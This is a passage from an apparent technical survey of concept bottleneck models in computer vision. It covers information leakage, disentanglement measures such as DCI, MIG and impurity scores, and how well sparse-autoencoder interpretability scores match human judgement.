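With a 33-pixel limit, the scores contain roughly as much information about the species as the true labels do. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet-50's scores comes from outside a local patch.

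But smaller patches also remove some legitimate evidence. Concept accuracy falls along with species accuracy, because a shape or a wing pattern may not fit into nine pixels. The 9-pixel model's 16% is far below the reference band, so it has clearly lost evidence that the concepts need. Changing the network may also change more than its receptive field, so the researchers don't claim an exact breakdown of causes. And the near match between 43% and 37.5% is between a model trained on class-level labels and classifiers trained on instance-level ones. The 33-pixel model trained on instance-level labels reached only 25%.

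Joint training raised the species information in the 33-pixel model's scores from 43% to 55%, while its concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. This fits Havasi and colleagues' account, in which the class loss pulls the scores away from their concepts. Koh and colleagues saw no such drop on CUB, where their joint model matched the concept labels slightly better than the others. This may be because a network that sees the whole bird can recognise the species and get both the class and its class-level attributes right. A network limited to small patches can't do this as easily, so predicting the class may conflict with predicting the concepts.

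Sharing one set of weights among all concepts lowered the scores and did not add species information. For the 33-pixel BagNet, concept accuracy fell from 90% to 77% and species accuracy from 43% to 21%. With cosine matching, one image vector can match both "yellow" and "striped" only if those two concept vectors are almost the same, so when concepts share a patch, a closer match to one means a weaker match to another.

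The audit also found that the size of the network's features affects the concept scores. A standard CBM multiplies its features by a set of weights for each concept, so doubling all the features doubles every concept's score before the sigmoid. In one such model, differences in size explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores, and the angle between features and concept explained 0.3%. Removing the effect of size reduced species accuracy from 40% to 3%.

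They conclude that size carries information about the class. The fall might also come from training difficulties, since scores confined between −1 and 1 give the class predictor a narrow range of inputs. The cosine matching in the main experiment removes the effect of size from every version, so that experiment can't show which explanation is right.

The audit covers one dataset and didn't test corrections to the concepts. Its CBM and CEM used a different network and image cropping from the simpler model. The audit's separate checks of where the scores respond suggest that even the patch-limited model often relied on a bird's head to score concepts about its body.

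### Label-free CBMs

If human labels are part of the problem, other models can label the concepts instead. In a typical label-free CBM, a language model lists phrases that might distinguish the classes, such as "long orange beak". CLIP or another vision-language model then estimates how well each phrase fits each training image. The concept layer learns to reproduce these estimates, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from them. *Discover-then-Name* also avoids human labels, but it uses an SAE to find the concepts before naming them.

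Estimating concept labels with CLIP makes long concept lists practical and gives each image its own labels. But CLIP's estimate is usually based on the whole image, so "long orange beak" may score highly because the bird looks like a species that has one. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment in which the concept scores of label-free CBMs kept 87–90% of their value after the researchers deleted the image region that showed the concept.

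A longer list of concepts may still be incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that label-free models tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in the papers that introduced them, so their concepts must be missing something useful. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and a vision-language model that can recognise them, which is a problem in specialised fields.

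### The case for some leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a fault to remove. For instance, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the information that concept representations keep about the image, and reports less leakage and higher class accuracy on CUB and two other datasets. But Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concept list is incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles and its list doesn't include "scales", information about scales has to reach the class predictor some other way, or the model will make avoidable mistakes.

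He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra channel R to supply what the concepts C leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The right-hand side is the information that the image X adds about the class Y once the concepts are known. Localisation, which here does not refer to places in the image, requires each concept's information to stay in the part of the representation that a user would edit. If the extra channel also encodes red wings, changing the "red wing" score may have no effect.

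To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the class error after replacing every concept score with its true label. He tested the loss on CUB with only 22 concepts, using a hybrid CBM with 500 extra unnamed units. The hybrid model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without extra units. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well.

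He also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two CBMs that differed only in random seed. Without the added loss, the hybrid model's average was only 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures.

The weights support a narrower claim, that the hybrid model treats the most important concepts much as the CBM does. Five hundred small weights can still have a large combined effect, and the gain of 26 percentage points must come largely from the unnamed units, since the two models predict the concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial and replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. But if a model has no leakage, its list contains everything that influenced the answer, even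 though the list may not be enough to identify the bird.

Where a model stores the extra information also matters to users. A hybrid CBM keeps it in unnamed units, so users can at least see that the named concepts are not the whole explanation. A CEM instead mixes it into vectors labelled "red wings" and "curved beak". Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be useful, but they want researchers to find the source of any extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

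Espinosa Zarlenga himself says that reliable corrections require both benign leakage and a class predictor that responds to them properly. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026), a follow-up he co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

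## How is disentanglement between concepts measured?

Correcting a concept's score only makes sense if the model represents that concept separately from the others. Suppose a face model has tokens for "beard" and "smile". If the beard token also responds to smiles, editing it will change both. If the model spreads beards over five tokens, each may respond only to beards, but a user has to find and edit all five. Even with exactly one token per concept, a model can still fail to detect half the beards.

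*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) defines three separate scores, known together as DCI. Disentanglement is high if each unit represents one concept, completeness is high if only a few units represent each concept, and informativeness is high if the units together contain all the information about the concepts.

### From importances to scores

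DCI uses a probe that predicts each labelled concept from all the tokens at once, and measures how much the probe relies on each token. For a linear probe, this is the size of the token's weight. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of decisions that use the token. These values form a matrix R, where R_ij is the importance of token i for concept j.

Dividing each row by its sum gives shares P_ij, and the disentanglement score of token i is

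D_i = 1 − H(P_i), with H(P_i) = −Σⱼ P_ij log_K P_ij

where K is the number of concepts. H is the entropy of the row, which is 0 if one concept has all the importance and 1 if all concepts share it equally. With two concepts, a token with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47, so it scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. A token with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0. The overall score is an average that weights each token by its share of the total importance, so unused tokens hardly count.

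Completeness applies the same formula to the columns. Suppose two tokens each have half the importance for "beard", and a third has all the importance for "smile". Every token holds one concept, so disentanglement is 1, but the completeness score for "beard" is 1 − log₃ 2 ≈ 0.37. Feature splitting in an SAE lowers completeness in the same way.

Informativeness is calculated from the probe's prediction error, so it depends on how powerful the probe is. Disentanglement and completeness also depend on the probe. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values, and trained several networks to compress each image into ten numbers. One network scored 0.66 for disentanglement with a linear probe and 0.90 with a random forest. DCI scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same kind of probe.

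The number of concepts also affects the score. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects that a unit can represent one concept well and all others equally poorly, yet still have high entropy. For example, with CUB's 112 concepts, a token with half its importance on "red wings" and the rest spread evenly over the other 111 concepts scores 0.35. A token with half on "red wings" and half on "curved beak" scores 0.85, although it mixes two concepts.

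DCI also depends on the axes. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a representation that mixes all the concepts in equal amounts. Its disentanglement score is 0, even though a linear probe can recover every concept perfectly. That score is appropriate for someone who wants to edit single tokens, but it misleads someone who only wants to know whether the information is easy to read. The paper therefore adds an explicitness score, which is high if a simple probe does as well as a complex one.

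### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a measure that needs no probe. It uses mutual information, I(z; v), the amount by which knowing a unit's value z reduces uncertainty about a concept v. For each concept, the mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two units that are most informative about it:

MIG = average over concepts of [I(best unit; v) − I(second-best unit; v)] / H(v)

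where H(v) is the concept's entropy, the most that any unit could reveal about it. If half the faces have beards, the entropy is 1 bit. With 0.8 bits in the best token and 0.3 in the next, the gap is 0.5. If a rotation mixes the tokens so that both are equally informative, the gap falls to 0.

The MIG measures completeness more than disentanglement. *FAVAE* (2019) points out that it can be high even when a single unit encodes all the factors. For example, if one token took a different value for each of the four combinations of beard and smile, and the other tokens carried no information, the MIG would be 1, but DCI would give that token a disentanglement score of 0.

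### Why data alone cannot settle it

Both measures need labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training without labels cannot, in general, separate the concepts. Suppose two or more independent factors z generate the images, with density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z, yet f(z) has the same distribution as z.

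A rotation shows why. Let z₁ be an object's size and z₂ its brightness, each following the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

This turns the round cloud by 45 degrees, so it looks the same, and u₁ and u₂ are still independent. But each now mixes size with brightness. An image generator that first undoes the rotation will produce the same pictures from u as the original does from z, so anyone who has only the pictures can't tell which pair of factors is the real one. If the cloud isn't round, one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the stretching.

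The theorem still allows disentanglement under assumptions about the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the assumptions built into six popular methods were good enough by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of mostly artificial images. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that which models count as well disentangled can depend on the measure.

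For SAEs, the extra assumption is sparsity. If only the "stripes" latent is active, the code is (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation turns it into (0.71, 0.71), with two active latents. Sparsity therefore favours the original axes. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because a code with many exact zeros doesn't have the kind of density it requires. But it shows why sparsity matters, since reconstruction error alone can't distinguish between the two sets of axes. Klotz and colleagues note that nothing guarantees latents will match human concepts unless the SAE's assumptions fit the structure of the data. In absorption they don't fit, because leaving robins out of the "bird" latent makes the code sparser.

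Labels solve the problem more directly, because training penalises a token that mixes beards with smiles. But they don't determine whether a bearded face should score 0.90 or 0.95, so other information can still leak into the score. They also don't constrain free tokens, which need some other assumption to separate them.

### Independence is the wrong target

Many disentanglement methods push units towards statistical independence. This is reasonable for Shapes3D, where the factors vary independently, but concepts in real images often occur together. Suppose that out of 100 bird photographs, 70 show both a beak and a wing, 10 only a beak, 10 only a wing, and 10 neither. A wing is then visible in 87.5% of the photographs with a beak, but in only half of those without one.

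If one token encodes exactly whether the beak is visible and another does the same for the wings, the tokens are correlated because the visibility of the two parts is correlated. Their mutual information gap is 0.88 rather than 1 because the beak token carries a little information about the wings. Making the tokens independent would require at least one of them to be wrong about some photographs.

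DCI works better on this example because a probe with a perfect wing token does not need the beak token. If the wing token is sometimes wrong, however, the probe will also use the beak token, and the disentanglement score will fall even though the beak token is still perfect.

### Comparing learned concepts with true labels

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore compare learned representations with the true labels instead of requiring independence. A beak token should predict wings as well as the true beak label does, and no better. For each pair of concepts i and j, they train a small network to predict the true label of j from the learned representation of i. They score each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with concept j above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

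These results fill a matrix π(ĉ, c). Repeating the procedure with the true labels as input gives a second matrix, π(c, c), and the oracle impurity score (OIS) is the distance between the two:

OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

where k is the number of concepts and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the bird example, the true beak label predicts wings with an AUC of 0.69. If the learned beak token reaches 0.90, it contains extra information about wings, and the difference is 0.21. If the wing token has the same fault and both tokens predict their own concepts perfectly, the OIS is √(0.21² + 0.21²) = 0.30. Predicting too badly also raises the score, so a high OIS can mean that a token lacks information about its own concept.

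To test the measure, the researchers planted impurities in artificial data with five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, each concept's score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 narrow bands and used the choice of band to encode which of the other four concepts were present. Any single score was then enough to identify all five concepts, although rounding it to 0 or 1 still gave the correct label for its own concept.

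| Measure (%) | Pure scores | Impure scores |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 100.0 | 99.5 |

DCI barely changes because its probe receives all five scores and can predict each concept from that concept's score, without using the hidden copies. The gap fails for a different reason. By definition it should be 0 for the impure scores, since every unit is fully informative about every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect the error comes from estimating mutual information, which depends on settings such as how finely the scores are divided into bins.

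Information about a concept can also be spread over several tokens, none of which reveals much on its own. The niche impurity score (NIS) measures this. A concept's "niche" is the set of tokens whose correlation with the concept is above a threshold. For each concept, a small network predicts the concept from the tokens outside its niche. The NIS is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the tokens outside a concept's niche contain no information about it.

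Unlike the OIS, the NIS doesn't subtract what the true labels would predict, so concepts that occur together in the data raise it. Even the pure scores in the artificial test had an NIS of 66%, compared with 72% for the impure ones. A token that correlates weakly with its own label can also raise the NIS. If a beak token has a correlation of only 0.6 with its label, it counts as one of the remaining tokens at every threshold above 0.6, and the network can use it to predict beaks.

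Impurity scores can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CBM on pictures of simple shapes, 75% of which had a background colour specific to their class. On pictures without these colours, the CBM still recognised the concepts but often got the class wrong, even though the concepts fully determine the class. Both of its impurity scores were higher than those of a CBM trained on clean data, which suggests that its concept scores also encoded the background.

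In a comparison of several kinds of model, CBMs had the purest individual concepts. Concept whitening, which also learns from labels, did no better than methods that use no labels. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that methods capturing the relationships between concepts more robustly also had a lower OIS on most of its datasets. But neither impurity score measures whether a concept is predicted from the right part of the image, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that both failed to detect models that use the wrong regions.

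### Measuring leakage in bits

The OIS also leaves out the class. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the fur score leaks which animal the picture shows, and this matters more to the final answer than any leak between fur and tail. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the two separately. Their concepts-task leakage for concept i is

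CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ_i is the learned score, c_i the true label and y the class. The true fur label provides no information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog, while the learned score provides all of it. If the two animals are equally common, the leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts:

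ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

Both measures are averaged over the concepts, and both allow for true concepts that are correlated.

Parisini and colleagues first compared two CBMs trained on Shapes3D that both predicted every concept and every class correctly. The models differed only in the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true labels, the model with the 0.1 weight was still always right, but the accuracy of the other fell to about 33%. CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the model with the 0.01 weight. The OIS varied too much between repeated measurements to distinguish the two.

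Hard CBMs with separately trained class predictors should have no leakage. On these models, CTL and ICL were close to zero, but the OIS was not, and it was often as high as for models that leaked badly.

For the main test, the researchers trained a range of CBMs on each dataset and compared the measures with the harm done by leakage. They calculated this harm as the accuracy of a class predictor trained on the true concepts, minus the model's accuracy after someone corrects all its concept scores. The table gives each measure's correlation with this harm, where 1 is a perfect match. TabularToy contains artificial numbers, dSprites contains simple shapes, and HAM10000 contains skin lesions.

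| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, weakly related | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, weakly related | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10000 | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

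Of Parisini and colleagues' two measures, only CTL has a higher correlation than the OIS on all eight datasets. ICL, which measures the same kind of leakage as the OIS, is slightly behind it on three, so their conclusion that both measures systematically outperform the OIS is too strong. CTL also has an advantage in this test, because it measures information about the class and the harm is a loss of class accuracy. The best evidence for the new measures comes from CUB and the skin lesions, where the OIS does much worse than either.

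The measures helped identify what causes leakage. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Restricting the class predictor to a linear rule when the true relationship was not linear increased it in 7 of 9, which is a drawback because people choose linear predictors to make models easier to explain. Raising the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

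CTL evaluates each score separately, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. Suppose each animal's fur score is either 0.90 or 0.95 at random, and its tail score is the same as its fur score for cats but the other value for dogs. Neither score alone helps identify the animal, so CTL is 0, but the two scores together always identify it.

Disentanglement is even harder to measure when concepts are represented as vectors, because estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of dimensions grows. For CEMs, Parisini and colleagues therefore could not subtract the information in the true labels from the information in the concept vectors, so they compared CEMs with each other instead. Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in the scores but made the vectors more informative about other concepts, so someone who checked only the scores would have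 concluded that the model had improved.

### Concepts hidden in the remainder

Separating named concepts such as "beard" and "smile" from each other is a different problem from separating them from information that has no name. The second problem arises in concept-residual models, which give the class predictor an unsupervised remainder alongside the named concepts. Examples are Havasi and colleagues' side channel and Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM, and Concept-SAE adds free tokens for the same reason. Parisini and colleagues warn that such a model can rely on the remainder so heavily that it bypasses its named concepts.

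The measures above are not designed to detect this. OIS, CTL and ICL compare each unit with its own label, and free tokens have no labels. Including the free tokens in DCI doesn't solve the problem either. If the beard token predicts beards perfectly, a free token that contains the same information doesn't improve the probe's predictions, so it may get no importance.

A better test is to remove the named tokens and try to predict "beard" from the rest. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021) does this for a method that separates labelled attributes of an image from unlabelled ones. It trains a linear classifier to predict each labelled attribute from the unlabelled part, and reports significantly less leakage than for earlier methods. But a linear classifier can miss information that a more flexible one would find. AlignSAE's penalty on correlation between named and free latents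 has the same weakness, because uncorrelated latents can still depend on each other.

It is also unclear what counts as a good result. A free token that records a broad jaw will predict beards better than chance, because men more often have both. One could compare this with how well the other true labels predict beards, as the OIS does, but the remainder is supposed to contain things that nobody has labelled. Pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, like those that Klotz and colleagues generated, avoid this problem. Given two pictures of the same bird, one with a plain belly and one with a striped belly, a classifier that reads only the remainder should do no better than chance at telling which is which.

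Even then, the remainder might contain the concept without affecting the model's answer. To test this for Concept-SAE, one could keep the named tokens of a clean-shaven face, replace its free tokens with those of a bearded man, and rebuild the activation. One would then apply a separate beard probe, trained on the model's original activations, to the rebuilt one. If the probe detects a beard much more often than after a swap between two clean-shaven men, the free tokens contain the concept in a form that survives reconstruction. Running the rest of the model on the rebuilt activation would show whether the beard information in the free tokens also changes the prediction. If it does, setting the "beard" score to zero will not fully remove the beard from what the model uses.

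## Do the scores for sparse dictionaries agree with human judgement?

The impurity and leakage scores need a label for each unit. A sparse autoencoder's latents are unlabelled, and there may be thousands of them, too many to check by eye. Researchers therefore score them automatically and hope the scores match how a person would judge the latents from the images.

### Two substitutes for a human judge

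The monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). As Chiaburu and colleagues implement it, the score of a latent is

MS = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ aᵢ aₗ Sᵢₗ, summed over all pairs of different images i and l

where n is the number of images, aᵢ is how strongly image i activates the latent (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and Sᵢₗ is the cosine similarity of the two images according to a separate vision model. A latent that responds only to zebras should score higher than one that responds equally often to zebras and teapots.

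A drawback of dividing by the number of all pairs is that a latent that responds to nearly every image can score higher than one that responds only to a few very similar images. Suppose there are ten images, which make 90 ordered pairs. A latent that responds fully to two images with a similarity of 1, and to nothing else, scores 2 × 1 / 90 = 0.02. A latent that responds fully to nine images with an average pairwise similarity of 0.3, and not to the tenth, scores 72 × 0.3 / 90 = 0.24. Dividing by the total weight of the pairs instead would give scores of 1 and 0.3.

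Pach and colleagues report that a large human study supported their score. They also found that sparsity and wider dictionaries raised the score, and that Matryoshka SAEs scored highest.

The automated interpretability score, which comes from research on language models, tests an explanation of the latent instead. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images:

1. They train an SAE on patch tokens.
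2. They divide each image into a grid of four by four squares, and LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, writes a caption for each square.
3. For each latent, they find the ten images that activate it most. Gemma, a language model, receives the captions of five of them along with the latent's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation.
4. Gemma then receives this explanation and the captions of ten more images, the other five strong ones and five random ones. It predicts the activation in all 160 squares.
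5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and 0 means that the explanation doesn't help. For one SAE trained on DINOv2's patch tokens, the average over 100 latents was 0.35. Shuffling the captions lowered it to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe. It also depends on the language model, as the same SAE scored only 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma.

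### Matching a concept to several latents

Klotz and colleagues use human labels directly. For each labelled concept, they look for latents that are active on the same images. They measure the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's images that show the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's images that the latent covers):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

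One latent may cover only part of a concept, so the paper's method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, can match a concept to a group of latents. Suppose a concept is present in the first four of eight images. Latent A is active on images 1 and 2, and latent B on images 3 to 5. A has no false alarms but misses half of the concept's images, so its F1 is 0.67. B also misses half and has one false alarm, so its F1 is 0.57. If the concept counts as present whenever either latent is active, the pair covers images 1 to 5, which gives a precision of 4/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

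The method builds the coalition one latent at a time. It starts with the latent that best matches the label, removes the images this latent covers, and then looks for the latent that best matches the rest. It stops when adding another latent no longer raises the F1, or after three latents in the default version. The selection works best with a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight. This makes sense because a later latent can cover images that earlier ones missed but can't remove images they wrongly included.

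Combining latents with "or" is the right rule for feature splitting, where "bird" has split into "robin" and "gull". Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with a different case, a "striped belly" divided between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. "Or" is the wrong rule there because the concept requires both latents, and "or" would also accept a striped back or a plain belly.

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance, even if its weights are random. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. This adjusted score is much higher when the latents are chosen to complement each other. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents on COCO, coalitions of up to ten latents scored 0.40, while the ten latents with the best individual matches scored 0.16.

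### Editing one attribute at a time

Klotz and colleagues built two sets of image pairs to expose matches with something that only occurs alongside the concept. The two images in each pair differ in a single labelled property.

For synCUB, the image generator Flux2 edited photographs of birds from 33 species. It received the original photograph, a reference image of the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast, and instructions to change nothing else. The final set has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. For synCOCO, Flux2 removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene, such as all the umbrellas. All 2,534 pairs in this set are removals, because adding objects would often have produced implausible scenes.

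The edits often failed. A classifier checked both sets first, and the researchers then reviewed every synCOCO pair that passed. They rejected 36% of these, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, they reviewed only the pairs that the classifier had flagged, and they estimate from a blind recheck that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty.

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures how the matched latents respond to an edit. A coalition counts as on if at least one of its latents is active. For each pair, a change from off to on counts as 1, a change from on to off as −1, and no change as 0. Averaging over the pairs gives Δ_add for the attribute that the edit adds and Δ_rem for the one it removes, and

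TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose 100 edits change birds' breasts from plain to striped. If the "striped" coalition switches on in 40 pairs and off in 10, Δ_add is 0.3. If the "plain" coalition switches off in 25 and on in 5, Δ_rem is −0.2, and the TAPAScore is 0.5. The maximum score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added, so Δ_add is set to 0.

### Trained, untrained and random

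Any useful score for an SAE should drop if the SAE has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Averaged over all latents, the monosemanticity score was nearly the same for all three on both CUB and COCO. Another existing score, which measures whether images keep the same nearest neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The F1 of the matches dropped clearly in both controls, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero.

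The result for monosemanticity may arise because CLIP already places similar pictures close together, so even a random direction in its space will tend to pick out pictures that resemble one another. This doesn't contradict Pach and colleagues' human study, because the score could rank individual latents roughly as people do even if its average doesn't show whether training has improved the dictionary. But an SAE's average monosemanticity means little unless the researchers also report the average for an untrained one.

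### Larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues then varied the size of the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents, using four kinds of SAE trained on whole-image vectors. With CLIP on CUB, larger TopK SAEs matched the labels better, up to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply, meaning that they responded worse when the labelled property changed. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the two measures followed a similar course, with matches peaking at 512 and 256 latents respectively.

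On COCO, matching levelled off or kept improving as the dictionaries grew, while the TAPAScore eventually declined for every kind of dictionary except Matryoshka. With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the declines were milder, and on synCUB the Matryoshka SAEs responded best at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries. That advice may not apply to SAEs trained on far more data, since CUB is small and some of the larger SAEs apparently overfitted it.

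They also conclude that matching and the TAPAScore are positively correlated. Across their SAEs, this holds on synCUB, but on synCOCO the correlation was near zero for coalitions and negative for single latents, so a good match there did not indicate a good response to edits.

For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each attribute on the same activations. On CUB with CLIP, every SAE's matches scored well below the probes. The probes had the advantage of training on the labels, but the gap shows that CLIP's vectors contain much readable information about these attributes that no small group of latents isolates.

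Coalitions for attributes that an edit left alone still changed state in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The synCUB rate is high for someone who wants to edit a single attribute, though Klotz and colleagues call these rates low. Some of the changes may come from faulty edits, and others from latents that belong to several coalitions. For example, "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may all share a latent for yellow.

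### When the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared scores across 27 configurations, combining three kinds of SAE, three vision models (DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP) and three sets of photographs. Each SAE had 12,288 latents. The three kinds were the original design with an L1 penalty (often called "vanilla"), TopK, and matching pursuit, which picks one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation and repeats this 100 times. The table shows their results averaged over the nine configurations for each kind of SAE.

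| SAE | Latents active per patch | Variance explained | Monosemanticity | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 96% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three designs reconstruct the activations well, so reconstruction doesn't help to choose between them. The best design depends on which interpretability score is used. Matching pursuit has the highest automated interpretability but the lowest monosemanticity.

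The monosemanticity scores follow the same order as the shares of active latents, and this order is the same for every combination of vision model and dataset. Dividing by all pairs would produce this pattern even if the latents were equally pure. Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated image similarity with a different vision model for each model they examined, so the scores for SigLIP's and DINOv2's latents may not be on the same scale.

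Their main conclusion is that the standard scores mostly don't correlate with one another or with automated interpretability. Only three pairs of scores had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from what was expected. For instance, sparser SAEs had more overlap between their dictionary directions, whereas under the linear representation hypothesis sparse codes should come with little overlap.

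These results are weaker evidence about SAEs as people normally use them, because the vanilla and TopK SAEs tested are not sparse in any useful sense. The vanilla SAE keeps half its latents active, so it uses about 6,000 of them to describe a patch token of 384 or 768 numbers. TopK keeps 20% active, or about 2,500. The 27 configurations also have only three levels of sparsity, one for each kind of SAE, so a correlation with sparsity could reflect other differences between the designs. The results do show that a dictionary can reconstruct well and score well on one interpretability measure but poorly on another.

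Scores also disagree for language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the scores used there ranked very different SAEs in a moderately similar order, with an average correlation of 0.44. For close variants of one design, the correlation was 0.08. Most published improvements to SAEs are small changes like these, so the choice of score can decide which variant appears better.

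To test automated interpretability against people, Chiaburu and colleagues gave participants the same two tasks as Gemma, but showed them the pictures instead of captions. Sixteen people gave usable answers about two latents, one for branches and one for water. Over 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true agreement could be anywhere from slight to strong.

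The comparison is also across images rather than latents. It suggests that Gemma and people often predicted well on the same images. It can't show whether the score would rank a hundred latents as people would, because it covers only two latents, both with very clear subjects.

### Asking people to point and describe

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran much larger experiments with people. They first found a fault in an older test, in which participants see images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. The researchers replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could apparently use the weak examples to rule out one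 answer. An earlier study had put ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32's score is further above its baseline.

Their replacement gives participants no wrong answer to eliminate. Participants see an artificial image that activates a latent as strongly as possible, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it responds in them. One group then clicks where they expect the latent to respond in a new photograph. Another group describes the latent in a short sentence.

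The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the last-layer patch tokens of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on class labels. The other four (DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, general-purpose models trained on large image collections without such labels. To compare latents that have similar roles, the researchers chose 559 ImageNet photographs and took the three latents that mattered most to a classifier's output on each. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

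A heatmap's values determine the score of a click. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. Then

s = 0.5 p / p_μ if the click is below the mean, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

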